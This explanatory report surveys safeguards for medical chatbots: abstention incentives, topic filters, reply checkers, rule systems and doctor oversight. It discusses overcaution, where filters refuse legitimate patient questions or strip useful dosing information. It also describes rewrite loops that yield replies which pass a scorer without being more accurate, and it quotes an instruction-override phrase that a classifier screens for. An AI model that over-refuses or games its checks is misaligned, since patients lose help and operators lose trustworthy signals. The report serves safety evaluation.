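Many tests give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages developers to build models that guess. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a different incentive. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned *r* points, a value the researchers varied. As in the scoring Kalai and colleagues propose, the best choice depends on *c*, the model's chance of being right. Abstaining scores better when *c* is less than (1 + *r*)/2. With *r* at 0.3, the model should answer only if it has at least a 65 percent chance of being right.

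The researchers tested this on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives results for Qwen-3-4B. They do not always add up to 100 percent.

| Points for "I don't know" (*r*) | Abstaining pays if *c* is below | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
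| 0 | 50% | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

A random guess among four answers is right 25 percent of the time, so with *r* at −0.5, abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, and the model stopped abstaining. With *r* at 0.3, the model gave far fewer wrong answers but left 41 percent of the questions unanswered.

Jha and colleagues compare this last result with the original model's performance when it could not abstain, which was 67.5 percent right and 32.5 percent wrong. The first row of the table is a fairer baseline because it shows the untrained model with "I don't know" as an option. Compared with that baseline, training reduced both wrong and correct answers by about 17 percentage points, so the model lost roughly one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but probably not for questions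 about parking. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question when *r* was 0.3, which earned it an average of 0.3 points. Before training, with no option to abstain, it had been right only 46.8 percent of the time, which would earn an average of −0.06 points. An operator that trains its own model therefore needs to check that the model still answers questions.

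Granite had the opposite problem with open-ended mathematics questions. It almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were almost no such answers to reward. The researchers therefore first trained it on medical examples in which they had replaced 30 percent of the answers with "I don't know". Wrong answers in mathematics then fell from 54 to 26 percent, but correct answers also fell, from 46 to 35 percent.

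Operators can also encourage a model to abstain without training it. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared an instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient with an automatic gate. The gate scored how well three answers agreed, whether the answer stayed the same when the question was reworded, and how much of the answer appeared in the supplied text. It blocked the answer if the average of these three scores was too low.

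With GPT-4o, the gate let through seven of ten answers to questions whose two sources contradicted each other, because the model kept choosing the same source. A clinic could run into this if last year's leaflet said eight hours of fasting and this year's said ten. The instruction stopped all ten of these answers, but it made the model refuse one of ten questions it could have answered. Combining the two methods also stopped the contradictory cases but didn't prevent the unnecessary refusal. The test had only 50 questions, and its models are now old.

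### Rewriting until the reply passes

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system for answering patients' questions. A small model sorts each question by risk and looks for circumstances such as pregnancy. If important information is missing, the system can ask the patient multiple-choice questions. It then gives GPT-4o-mini instructions for the reply, such as not to prescribe.

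Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, scores the finished reply from 1 to 5 on both clinical safety risk and hallucination risk. The system releases the reply only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it sends the problems back to GPT-4o-mini for a rewrite, up to three times, and blocks the reply if it still fails. In one example, a reply attributed migraines to an invented cortisol mechanism and scored 3 for hallucination risk. The rewritten version mentioned genetic and environmental factors and passed.

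Between 98.7 and 99.8 percent of replies to three sets of test questions satisfied the system's own scoring model. On MedHallu, a set designed to test for medical hallucinations, the share was 99.5 percent, compared with 60 percent for GPT-4o-mini alone. These figures don't measure how many replies were true and safe, and no clinician checked the results.

The hallucination score is only moderately reliable. When Nasarian and colleagues tested it separately on true and false answers from MedHallu, it had an AUROC of 0.77 and was less sensitive to plausible errors. A false reply with a low score still counts as a success in the 99.5 percent figure. Rewriting a reply until it passes can also produce wording that gets a passing score but is no more accurate. Something similar happened in the cardiology study, where 36 of the 160 distinct claims became weaker or vaguer.

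CareGuardAI takes an average of 13.8 seconds per question, far longer than a probe does. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that it can be too cautious and send patients with low-risk questions to a doctor.

Nasarian and colleagues' main example suggests that this caution can remove useful information. A woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. The answer from GPT-4o-mini alone refers her to her doctor, explains that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and warns against regular or high doses. Nasarian and colleagues classify this as unsafe prescribing, although they cite guidelines that recommend aspirin for such women. CareGuardAI's answer states only that aspirin is sometimes used in specific circumstances and can carry risks, and refers her to her doctor or midwife. It passes both checks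 but omits pre-eclampsia and the difference between low and high doses.

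## How can a chatbot be kept to its subject?

A short reminder of the operator's rules after each question can make a chatbot much better at keeping to its subject, but can also make it refuse questions it should answer. Operators can also add a program that screens questions, write rules for how the conversation should go, or check each reply before the user sees it. Topic filters that do very well on test questions written by language models can do much worse on questions from real people.

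### Deciding what belongs to the subject

A patient with diabetes might ask a pharmacy's chatbot, set up to answer questions about medicines, for a dinner recipe. A strict topic filter would block the request because a recipe is not a medicine. But food affects blood sugar, and many people who inject insulin at mealtimes match the dose to the carbohydrate in the meal. If the chatbot refuses, the patient may miss information relevant to the medicine, but if it answers and gets the carbohydrate wrong, the patient may inject the wrong dose. The same request from someone taking antibiotics would plainly be off-topic, and the chatbot may not be able to tell from the message alone which patient sent it.

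The pharmacy must decide what the chatbot may discuss before a filter can settle this case. It might let the chatbot explain how meals affect a medicine but have it refer patients elsewhere for recipes. Even written rules can conflict. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) includes the system prompt of an assistant that books eye exams. The prompt allows general advice on eye health, including warning signs of vision problems, but no diagnoses or medical opinions. A patient who asks whether flashes of light are a warning sign wants general information, but may also want an opinion on their own eyes, which the prompt forbids.

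### Reminders after the user's message

Lei and colleagues tested two reminders on *OffTopicEval*, their test of whether models keep to a narrow job. One told the model to "forget the above text and focus on the system prompt" and then respond. The other asked it to restate the question in its shortest form before answering, which should remove any wording that disguises an off-topic question. The table shows English scores before and after the system prompt reminder, and the last column gives the score with the restated question.

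| Model | In scope, accepted (%) | Plainly off-topic, refused (%) | Disguised, refused (%) | Score | Score, question restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 69.7 → 98.4 | 4.2 → 85.4 | 53.9 → 95.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6 → 86.2 | 81.9 → 99.8 | 24.0 → 96.8 | 65.1 → 91.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 98.4 → 99.3 | 63.4 → 73.4 | 89.0 → 91.9 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 → 56.6 | 98.9 → 100 | 37.3 → 93.8 | 79.9 → 71.4 | 83.6 |
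| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 → 37.1 | 94.2 → 97.4 | 18.2 → 69.3 | 63.9 → 51.2 | 57.5 |

The reminder made Llama much better at refusing off-topic questions and barely reduced its acceptance of proper ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite already refused nearly all plainly off-topic questions, so the reminder mainly helped against disguised ones, and its acceptance of proper questions fell from 96.7 to 56.6 percent. A clinic that used Gemini with the reminder would turn away more than four in ten patients with ordinary booking questions to stop disguised requests that few patients would send. The reminder's wording may be part of the cause, because "the above text" includes the patient's question.

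The effect also depends on the language. With the same reminder, Mistral 24B's acceptance of proper questions rose from 73 to 80 percent in English, but fell from 75 to 30 percent in Chinese and from 67 to 19 percent in Hindi. A hospital whose patients speak several languages would have to test the reminder in each language.

Lei and colleagues also tried to shift a model's internal activity towards obeying the system prompt. For the appointment assistant MediScheduler, this raised the scores of three small open models by 4 to 12 points. But the operator needs access to the model's internals and has to search for the right setting for each model and task.

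### Separate filters for questions

A separate filter can stop an off-topic question before the main model answers it. *Retrieval-augmented* chatbots can base this filter on the similarity scores from their document search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that averages the cosine similarity between a question and the retrieved passages, and rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. It makes a further check after generating the answer, with a threshold of 0.5. Such a filter also rejects relevant questions when the search finds nothing useful. But it would let a patient ask a clinic's chatbot for a diagnosis if the chatbot's documents include leaflets on the same symptoms.

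A language model can screen messages using detailed rules. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a service for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. Before the service runs a search, a model labels each message as on-topic or off-topic. It lets through greetings and questions about data formats or laboratory methods, and declines sales pitches, job applications and spam. The drawback is that every message requires an extra model call.

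Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, showed how to build a smaller and faster filter before a chatbot has any users. Working at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, they first described what counts as off-topic and listed difficult cases, such as very short messages and attempts to get round the limits. They then used GPT-4o to write system prompts for many imaginary chatbots, with on-topic and off-topic messages for each. For a chatbot about healthcare policy, a request for a Python program would be off-topic.

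This produced more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user message. The team used some of them to train small models as filters that estimate the probability that a message is off-topic for its system prompt. Because the filter also takes the system prompt as input, a clinic can use it with its own prompt without retraining it. The clinic can also choose the probability above which the filter blocks a message.

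The team tested the filters on 17,201 further pairs from GPT-4o, about half of them off-topic.

| Filter | Off-topic messages caught (%) | Flags that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, reads prompt and message together | 99 | 99 |
| Small model, reads prompt and message separately | 95 | 99 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 99 | 95 |
| GPT-4o, told in its system prompt to refuse | 97 | 94 |
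| Cosine similarity between prompt and message | 42 | 97 |

The small models took about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics chip. Their slight advantage over GPT-4o mini matters when few messages are off-topic. If 50 of a clinic's 1,000 messages were off-topic, both the best small model and GPT-4o mini would catch nearly all of them at these rates. But the small model would wrongly flag about 10 proper messages, compared with about 50 for GPT-4o mini.

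Chua and colleagues also paired harmful requests from three collections with random system prompts. The small model that reads the system prompt and the request together, which had done best on GPT-4o's messages, caught 74 to 83 percent of the requests. The one that reads them separately caught 86 to 99 percent. An operator who chose between the two based on GPT-4o's messages would have picked the weaker filter for harmful requests.

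Both small models assess a single message without the conversation before it. If a patient replies "yes, the second one", the system prompt is the filter's only context.

### A test on real questions

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) of the bank JPMorgan tested a similar filter on questions from real users. The filter protects a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. To train it, the researchers had 250 on-topic questions from users but also needed off-topic ones.

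One language model, the generator, wrote 250 off-topic questions. A second model, the discriminator, received a real question and a generated one, and had to identify the real one and give reasons. A third model used those reasons to improve the generator's instructions, so that the generated questions became more like real ones. Without this process, the filter might learn to recognise artificial writing instead of the subject.

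The finished filter, a model with a billion parameters, classified 76 percent of 200 real questions correctly. Only 46 of the questions were off-topic, so a filter that let everything through would have been right 77 percent of the time. The finished filter's F1 scores for proper and off-topic questions averaged 0.66. Combined with its accuracy, this implies that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 proper ones.

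GPT-5.2 did worse, with an average F1 score of 0.45, which implies that it caught only about two of the 46. Another language model had written GPT-5.2's instructions, and a bank employee who knew the product might have written better ones. The small model also scored 0.45 when the researchers trained it on questions from a single pass of the generator, so the discriminator's feedback seems to have helped.

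The bank's test and the Singapore test used different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the gap is wide enough that a clinic should not trust a filter's score on generated messages. The clinic needs to collect some of its patients' real questions and have staff label them.

### Looking for advice instead of topics

A topic filter can easily miss a chatbot that exceeds its role. In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) instead use a detector that looks for health advice in the model's reply. They define health advice as an explicit recommendation about what a person should do, and the detector flags it whether it is good or bad.

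The researchers, most of them at IBM, wanted training examples that read like a chatbot's replies. They took sentences from existing collections and had Llama-3.1-8B write a question that each sentence might answer, then answer that question itself. To save work, they grouped similar replies, labelled the central one in each group by hand and gave the others in the group the same label.

The detector classified 85.3 percent of a benchmark's texts correctly, compared with 81.6 percent for GPT-4o, a far larger model. But it caught only 85 percent of the medical advice, while GPT-4o caught 93 percent. GPT-4o was less accurate overall because about a fifth of the texts it flagged were not medical advice, twice the detector's share. A clinic that cares most about stopping medical advice might still prefer GPT-4o.

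The definition of advice doesn't quite fit a clinic's needs either. It includes recommendations that the clinic wants its chatbot to give, such as "Drink only water for ten hours before the test." The detector would probably also let through "These symptoms point to migraine," which is a diagnosis but recommends nothing.

### Rules for the course of a conversation

With *NeMo Guardrails*, free software from NVIDIA, an operator can specify what the chatbot does after each type of message. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe how it works. The operator writes short scripts in a language called Colang, and the software runs them between the user and the model in three stages:

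1. The model reduces the user's message to a short phrase, such as "ask for a diagnosis". To guide it, the software shows it similar examples from the operator.
2. If a script covers that phrase, the software follows the script. If none does, the model chooses the next step by analogy with the existing scripts.
3. The model writes a reply that carries out the step, for instance by explaining that it cannot give a diagnosis.

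Older dialogue systems could handle only the message types that their designers had listed, but this model can generalise. In the researchers' example, an assistant with a script for booking bus tickets can also handle a request for a flight. This flexibility can help a clinic, but it is also risky because the chatbot might treat a request to change a dose like a request to change an appointment.

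Which script the software follows also depends on the phrase the model chooses. If a patient asks to move an appointment and mentions chest pain in the same message, the model may label it as a request to reschedule, and the software will follow the wrong script. When Rebedea and colleagues tested the method on 231 banking questions of 77 types, they found that operators need to supply at least three examples of each type to get good results. They advise against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety, and recommend combining it with limits the model has learned in training.

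### Training on distractions

Sreedhar and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, created data for such training. They had language models write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health, banking and travel. Each conversation follows a detailed system prompt. The models also wrote messages that lead away from the task. The researchers inserted these at various points in the conversations and gave a standard refusal as the correct reply.

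The researchers tested the trained models on banking, which they had left out of the training. Because generated distractions might be too easy, two experts wrote 100 more by hand.

| Model | Generated distractions caught (%) | Human-written distractions caught (%) | Proper messages wrongly refused, human-written test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 74.0 | 52.5 | 0.3 |
| NVIDIA 43B, before this training | 22.9 | 10.1 | 0.9 |
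| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4's conversations | 99.2 | 74.7 | 0.5 |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral's conversations | 99.8 | 94.9 | 3.3 |

After training on about a thousand conversations, a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, caught 81 percent of the human-written distractions, up from 16 percent. That is a large effect for so little training data, but the test was small, with 100 distractions in a single field.

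One example shows why the human-written distractions were harder. After an assistant books a flight to Miami, a request for a good book to read is an obvious change of subject. A question about the best beaches near Miami is also outside the assistant's job, but it follows naturally from the booking. Two thirds of the generated distractions only left the permitted subject, compared with a third of the human-written ones. The human-written ones more often broke other rules, such as those on tone or forbidden subjects. A patient's mention of a headache while booking a visit is much more like the question about beaches than the request for a book.

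NVIDIA has since used this data to train separate filters. One of these, *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, from 2025, reads the system prompt and the whole conversation, then labels the latest message as on-topic or off-topic. It can therefore interpret replies that depend on earlier messages, such as "yes, the second one". But in *NeMo Guardrails* it checks only users' messages, according to NVIDIA, so it would not flag an unrequested diagnosis from the chatbot.

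NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B*, released in November 2025, fills that gap. It is half the size and checks both the user's message and the reply against a policy the operator writes, such as "no medical diagnoses". The operator can also have it explain its decisions, which takes longer but helps with complicated policies.

### Checking and rewriting replies

*Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* (Waaler, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that checks every reply from a chatbot about schizophrenia. The chatbot uses GPT-4 and answers from a manual of about 12,000 words for patients and their carers. The filter uses three language models, called "judges", with different instructions. One compares the reply with the passage it cites, another looks at claims without a citation, and the third checks the tone and whether the chatbot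 has taken on a role such as therapist.

GPT-3.5 checks replies first because it is cheaper than GPT-4. If any of its three judges flags a reply, GPT-4 checks it again and gives reasons. Another model edits the replies that GPT-4 rejects. The chatbot also receives the criticism, which should make it less likely to repeat the mistake later in the conversation.

Waaler and colleagues first considered allowing only statements that the manual supports, but this was too strict. The manual recommends a healthy diet without defining one, so the chatbot might not have been able to say that vegetables are healthy. The final rules allow an unsupported statement if it is uncontroversial and relevant to managing schizophrenia, but the chatbot must say that the manual doesn't support it and suggest checking with a professional.

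To test the filter, the researchers talked to the chatbot until it began to drift towards advice on diet, social skills or activism. They then used another model as the user to draw it further off topic. Three people rated 36 replies with the filter and 36 without it on a scale from 0 to 4. Of the filtered replies, 29 (81 percent) scored at least 3, compared with three (8 percent) of the unfiltered ones. Five of the nine filtered conversations still contained a reply that scored 0, but the chatbot recovered in three of them.

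These scores measure honesty more than staying on the subject. A chatbot that gives unsupported advice could earn two points for admitting that the advice is unsupported and two for telling the user to verify it. In one example, the chatbot gives tips on how to show interest in a conversation, adds both warnings and receives full marks. A clinic that wants no such advice would need a stricter test.

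The filter did not seem overcautious. It flagged two of ten replies to ordinary questions about schizophrenia, and most raters agreed with both decisions. But no patients took part, Waaler both programmed the chatbot and designed the tests, and the team tuned the judges on scenarios similar to those in the experiment.

### One check or several?

Waaler and colleagues used three judges because the models' verdicts matched people's better when each had a narrow task. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) made the opposite choice for GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance. Testers who tried to make it misbehave had found problems that GDS did not expect to fix with better instructions. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) weighs three ways of checking replies:

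| Design | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Clear which rule a reply broke; easy to adjust | Slower, more expensive, may exceed usage limits |
| One call for all the rules | Faster and cheaper | Less transparent; a complicated prompt may fail |
| A specially trained model | Accurate and tailored | Needs many examples and retraining |

GDS chose one call to GPT-4o because accuracy had been good in tests and the deadline for a pilot was close. GDS accepted that some bad replies would get through in a closed pilot, and was more concerned that false alarms would block useful answers. A clinic with a few hundred messages a day has less reason to limit model calls and could more easily run several checks.

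An operator can also save time by checking messages against simple rules first. *ECHO* (Külçe, Esen and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in a Turkish assistant for people with chronic illnesses. The software takes under a thousandth of a second to look for word patterns that suggest an attempt to override its instructions, an explicit crisis or a plainly unrelated request, such as one for computer code. Only messages that match none of these patterns go on to a classifier, which sorts them into nine categories, including medication questions, acute medical risk and self-harm risk.

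The assistant's response depends on the category. If the category is acute medical risk, it tells the user to seek emergency care at once. On 508 questions, the classifier caught 90.6 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the safe ones. The unsafe questions it missed were typically serious problems that sounded like routine questions. *ECHO*'s filter screens only what users write, mainly for danger, so a request for a recipe would probably pass even if the operator considered it off-topic.

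### Asking what the user means

A chatbot can respond in ways other than a full answer or a refusal. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that a model now sorts messages by the user's purpose, such as greeting the chatbot, requesting advice or asking a question that official guidance can answer, and then picks a suitable type of response. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant page. Separate checks still screen questions and replies. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* says the reply check looks for content including personal data, advice on illegal activities and political rhetoric.

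GOV.UK Chat also asks follow-up questions when a request is ambiguous. These helped it answer 88 percent of in-scope questions in pilots, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. Responses took 10.7 seconds on average. Most users found this acceptable, but they were more satisfied when testers simulated faster replies. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), GDS opened the chatbot to users of the government's app on 26 March 2026, at first without publicity so that it could watch how people used it.

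The pharmacy's chatbot could handle the recipe request the same way. It could ask whether the patient takes insulin with meals, explain the advice on food and insulin in its leaflets, and suggest asking a dietitian for the recipe.

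## When should replies be scripted, checked by fixed rules or approved by a person?

Prewritten replies work best when a mistake could do serious harm and the right answer hardly varies, for example when someone mentions suicide. Fixed rules are useful for requirements that software can check reliably, such as including an emergency number in a reply. A professional should approve a patient's diagnosis or treatment, provided the patient can safely wait. Researchers have tested versions of all these safeguards, but mostly in small or simulated trials.

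### Four designs for the same message

Suppose a patient writes to a pharmacy's chatbot, "I think I took my evening insulin twice." A double dose can make blood sugar dangerously low, so the patient needs advice within minutes. The table compares four ways to handle the message.

| Design | How the chatbot replies | Predictability | Flexibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scripting | Software recognises a double dose and sends a text that a pharmacist wrote | Staff can read every possible reply in advance | Low | A lot of writing at the start, little per reply |
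| Generation inside a script | A model acknowledges the patient's worry in its own words, then the script adds the fixed advice | High for the advice, lower for the rest | Moderate | Writing, model calls and testing |
| Fixed rules on generated replies | A model writes everything, and software blocks a reply that names a dose or lacks an emergency number | Depends on how well the software reads the conversation | High | Experts' time to write rules, extra seconds per reply |
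| Professional approval | A pharmacist corrects a draft before the patient sees it | Depends on the pharmacist's attention | Highest | A pharmacist's time for every reply, and a wait for the patient |

The script fails if the software does not recognise the message, perhaps because the patient writes "did my jab again by mistake". A pharmacist would understand that but may be busy with a customer. The pharmacy could use both, sending the scripted advice immediately and alerting the pharmacist. It would have to test the combination again after every change, since Tessa's problems began when its supplier added generated replies to a scripted chatbot.

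### Woebot: generated replies inside a script

Woebot was a chatbot that led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to question unhelpful thoughts. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions in a trial that began in October 2023. For two weeks, 81 adults used a generative version and 79 used a rule-based one. Both versions asked how the user felt, identified a problem and offered a suitable exercise. In the generative version, a language model wrote some of the text within this structure.

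A message to the generative version had to pass several checks:

1. **Crisis classifier.** This program looked for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a mention of having recently done so. The app did not send such messages to the language model and offered the user a list of helplines instead.
2. **Topic classifier.** A small model, trained on labelled examples from Woebot, looked for gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The app steered these users back to the exercise.
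3. **Prompt rules.** The app sent the remaining messages to the language model with instructions not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
4. **Output checks.** Microsoft's content filter screened both the prompt and the reply for harmful content. The app then checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words.

If a user asked whether to double their antidepressant dose, the topic classifier might well let the question through. The main safeguard against a bad answer would then be the instruction in the prompt, because the output checks were not designed to recognise medical advice.

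The instruction seems to have worked. After the trial, two team members read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the four prompt rules. They considered four replies undesirable for other reasons. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they felt "hungover". It told them that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

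The generative version was also better at summarising users' problems. After users described a problem, the app summarised it and asked whether the summary was right. Users confirmed 286 of 292 summaries (98 percent) in the generative version and 178 of 258 (69 percent) in the rule-based one. However, the two groups were about equally satisfied (23.5 and 24.0 points) and reported the same bond with the chatbot at the end, so the better summaries had no obvious wider benefit over the two weeks.

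These results cannot show that the generative version was safe. The researchers excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or had attempted suicide in the previous year, so few of the people the crisis classifier was meant for took part. All the authors worked for Woebot's maker, and their team also judged the replies. The rules did not cover accuracy, so a false statement about anxiety could have passed.

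The number of replies is also too small to rule out rare failures. Even if all 2,207 were independent, finding no failures would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 740. At that rate, a service that sent 10,000 replies a day would have about 14 failures a day. The real uncertainty is larger because the replies came from conversations with only 81 people. The main model, text-davinci-003, is long obsolete, and a newer one might follow the same prompt better or fail in other ways.

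### Four rules from two clinicians

Developers usually write a chatbot's safety rules and ask clinicians to rate the results. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians more control by having two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology correct and finalise four checks the team had drafted for replies about mental health.

| Check | When it applies | What the reply must do | If the reply fails |
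|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis resource | The user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm | Contain 988 (the US crisis line) or 911 | Replace it with a crisis message |
| Referral | Distress or difficulty functioning is at least moderate, or the user is in crisis | Suggest a licensed professional | Keep it and add a referral |
| Medication | Always | Give no dose or instructions for a medicine it names | Block it |
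| Non-reinforcement | The conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating | Give no numeric target and not approve of the behaviour | Block it |

The checks use sixteen facts about the exchange. Seven concern the user's message, such as whether it mentions a lethal method and how severe the distress is, and nine concern the reply, such as whether it names a medicine or gives a dose. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, supplies fifteen of the facts, and ordinary software supplies the other by searching the reply for "988" or "911". The rules then turn the facts into a decision, and the same facts always lead to the same decision.

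Suppose someone with an eating disorder asks whether 1,200 calories a day is enough, and the chatbot answers that 1,200 is too low. The system blocks this reply because it contains a number, even though the reply argues against the diet. Both clinicians chose this strict reading. The same rule could have stopped Tessa's advice to cut up to 1,000 calories a day.

Lyu and colleagues used a solver, a program that can prove whether a set of logical rules always has a given property. It proved seven properties, including that disordered eating never triggers the crisis check unless there are also signs of a crisis. Another program confirmed that each of the 393,216 possible combinations of facts leads to exactly one decision. When a clinician changes a rule, the solver can check within seconds whether the properties still hold.

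### The rules compared with an LLM judge

The usual alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the rules and the conversation and makes a decision. Lyu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge too, so that the two methods would differ as little as possible. The methods produced the same decision in only 104 of 294 conversations (35 percent).

| | Rule system | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
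| Replies with 988 or 911 wrongly flagged as lacking a crisis resource | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False crisis alarms, by the clinicians' labels | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
| Missing crisis resources overlooked | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Apparently harmless conversations blocked | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Time per conversation | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

Fixed rules have the clearest advantage in the first row. When the researchers asked Llama only whether a reply contained a recognised crisis resource, it answered yes for 54 of the 55 replies it had wrongly flagged when acting as a judge. It could find the resource but did not apply the rule correctly. The judge did not receive the result of the text search, which would have helped it. This also suggests that an operator should use a text search for this check.

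The judge flagged fewer harmless conversations than the rule system did. In this small sample, the rule system caught no more cases of missing crisis resources than the judge. A clinic that installed the rule system as tested would block many more acceptable replies.

### Why proved rules can still lead to wrong decisions

The solver can prove that the rules treat the facts consistently, but not that the facts are right. For instance, the clinicians decided that "I can't take it anymore" can signal a crisis if the person means their life, but not if they mean a breakup. The solver can guarantee that the crisis check applies whenever the model flags acute distress. But if the model misclassifies a suicidal person's message as being about a breakup, it may not flag any distress, and the system may pass a reply without a crisis number even though every rule worked as designed.

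Such misreadings are common enough to matter. The clinicians judged the crisis check relevant to 18 of the messages they labelled, and the model detected a crisis signal in 15 of those. It also detected a crisis signal in 30 of the other 76 messages.

If the model cannot determine a fact, the system assumes the worst, treating unclear distress as high and an unclear subject as self-harm. To measure whether this caution blocks too many replies, the researchers used 500 borderline prompts from a benchmark of over-refusal. The system blocked 30 of the 500 replies (6 percent) at first, and 80 (16 percent) after the researchers revised the rules to reflect the clinicians' decisions and reworded the questions they put to the model.

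The main cause of this increase was a narrower definition of acute distress. It left the model undecided in 56 conversations, and the cautious default classified all 56 as crises. The new rules themselves contributed little, since only one decision in 500 changed when the researchers applied them to the model's old answers. The researchers could trace the problem because the system records the facts behind each decision. A judge's verdict gives them much less to inspect.

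In the revised system, only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged, and 364 received an added referral. The researchers calculated that the system would block 24 replies if it treated unclear facts as harmless. If it sent every conversation with an unclear fact to a person, staff would have to review 431 of the 500. After seeing these figures, the clinicians kept the cautious default.

Lyu and colleagues say the system is not ready for use. It assesses each exchange separately, so it can miss a risk that becomes clear only over several messages. It also recognises only US numbers, so a hospital outside the US would have to adapt and retest it.

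### What should happen in a crisis

When Woebot detected a crisis, it offered helplines, and the rule system replaces the chatbot's reply with a crisis message, but neither contacts anyone on the user's behalf. Other services involve staff directly. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two. Staff can take over conversations with Therabot, a mental health chatbot, within minutes. At the French company Alan, a doctor must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation.

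The right response depends partly on how much trouble a false alarm causes. Suppose a clinic's chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day, and five of the people are in crisis. If it recognised crises as well as Llama did in the test by Lyu and colleagues, it would find about four of the five and raise about 390 false alarms. Showing a helpline number unnecessarily 390 times would be a minor problem, but having a nurse spend five minutes on each false alarm would take almost 33 hours of work a day. The clinic could show the number at the slightest sign of danger and call the nurse only for stronger signs, though it would have to check how many real crises the stricter test misses.

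The number should also appear reliably. In tests of ChatGPT Health, adding laboratory results to a message about suicide made the crisis alert disappear. A fixed rule that responds only to the crisis signal would avoid that failure, as long as the classifier still detects the signal.

Some operators must escalate certain cases. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes an agreement that requires the AI to pass on any case with signs of self-harm, mania or worsening symptoms. Patients can also ask for human review at any point. New York prohibits companion chatbots that lack reasonable procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a page from the maker of a wellbeing app, Moen (2026) counted eleven states that had laws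 by October 2026 requiring companion chatbots to refer people in crisis to help.

### A doctor who approves the advice afterwards

Live supervision needs a doctor during every conversation. Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested an alternative using AMIE, an experimental chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Their version, guardrailed AMIE, can collect information but is not allowed to give individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A doctor reviews the case later and decides what to tell the patient.

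AMIE first asks about symptoms and medical history, then asks more specific questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses. It then summarises what it has learned and invites corrections. A second model checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and can have the reply rewritten up to three times. The researchers added this filter because worried patients may press AMIE for a diagnosis. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE replied that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

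AMIE then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. The doctor reviews both alongside the full conversation, edits them if necessary, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played 60 patients in text conversations with AMIE and two comparison groups. One group was doctors with about five years' experience or less, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. Like AMIE, both groups had to write notes for a more experienced doctor and avoid giving individual advice. The reviewing doctors did not know whether AMIE or a person had conducted each interview.

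| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice (%) | 90.0 | 91.7 | 71.7 |
| First diagnosis correct, by an automated grader (%) | 81.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
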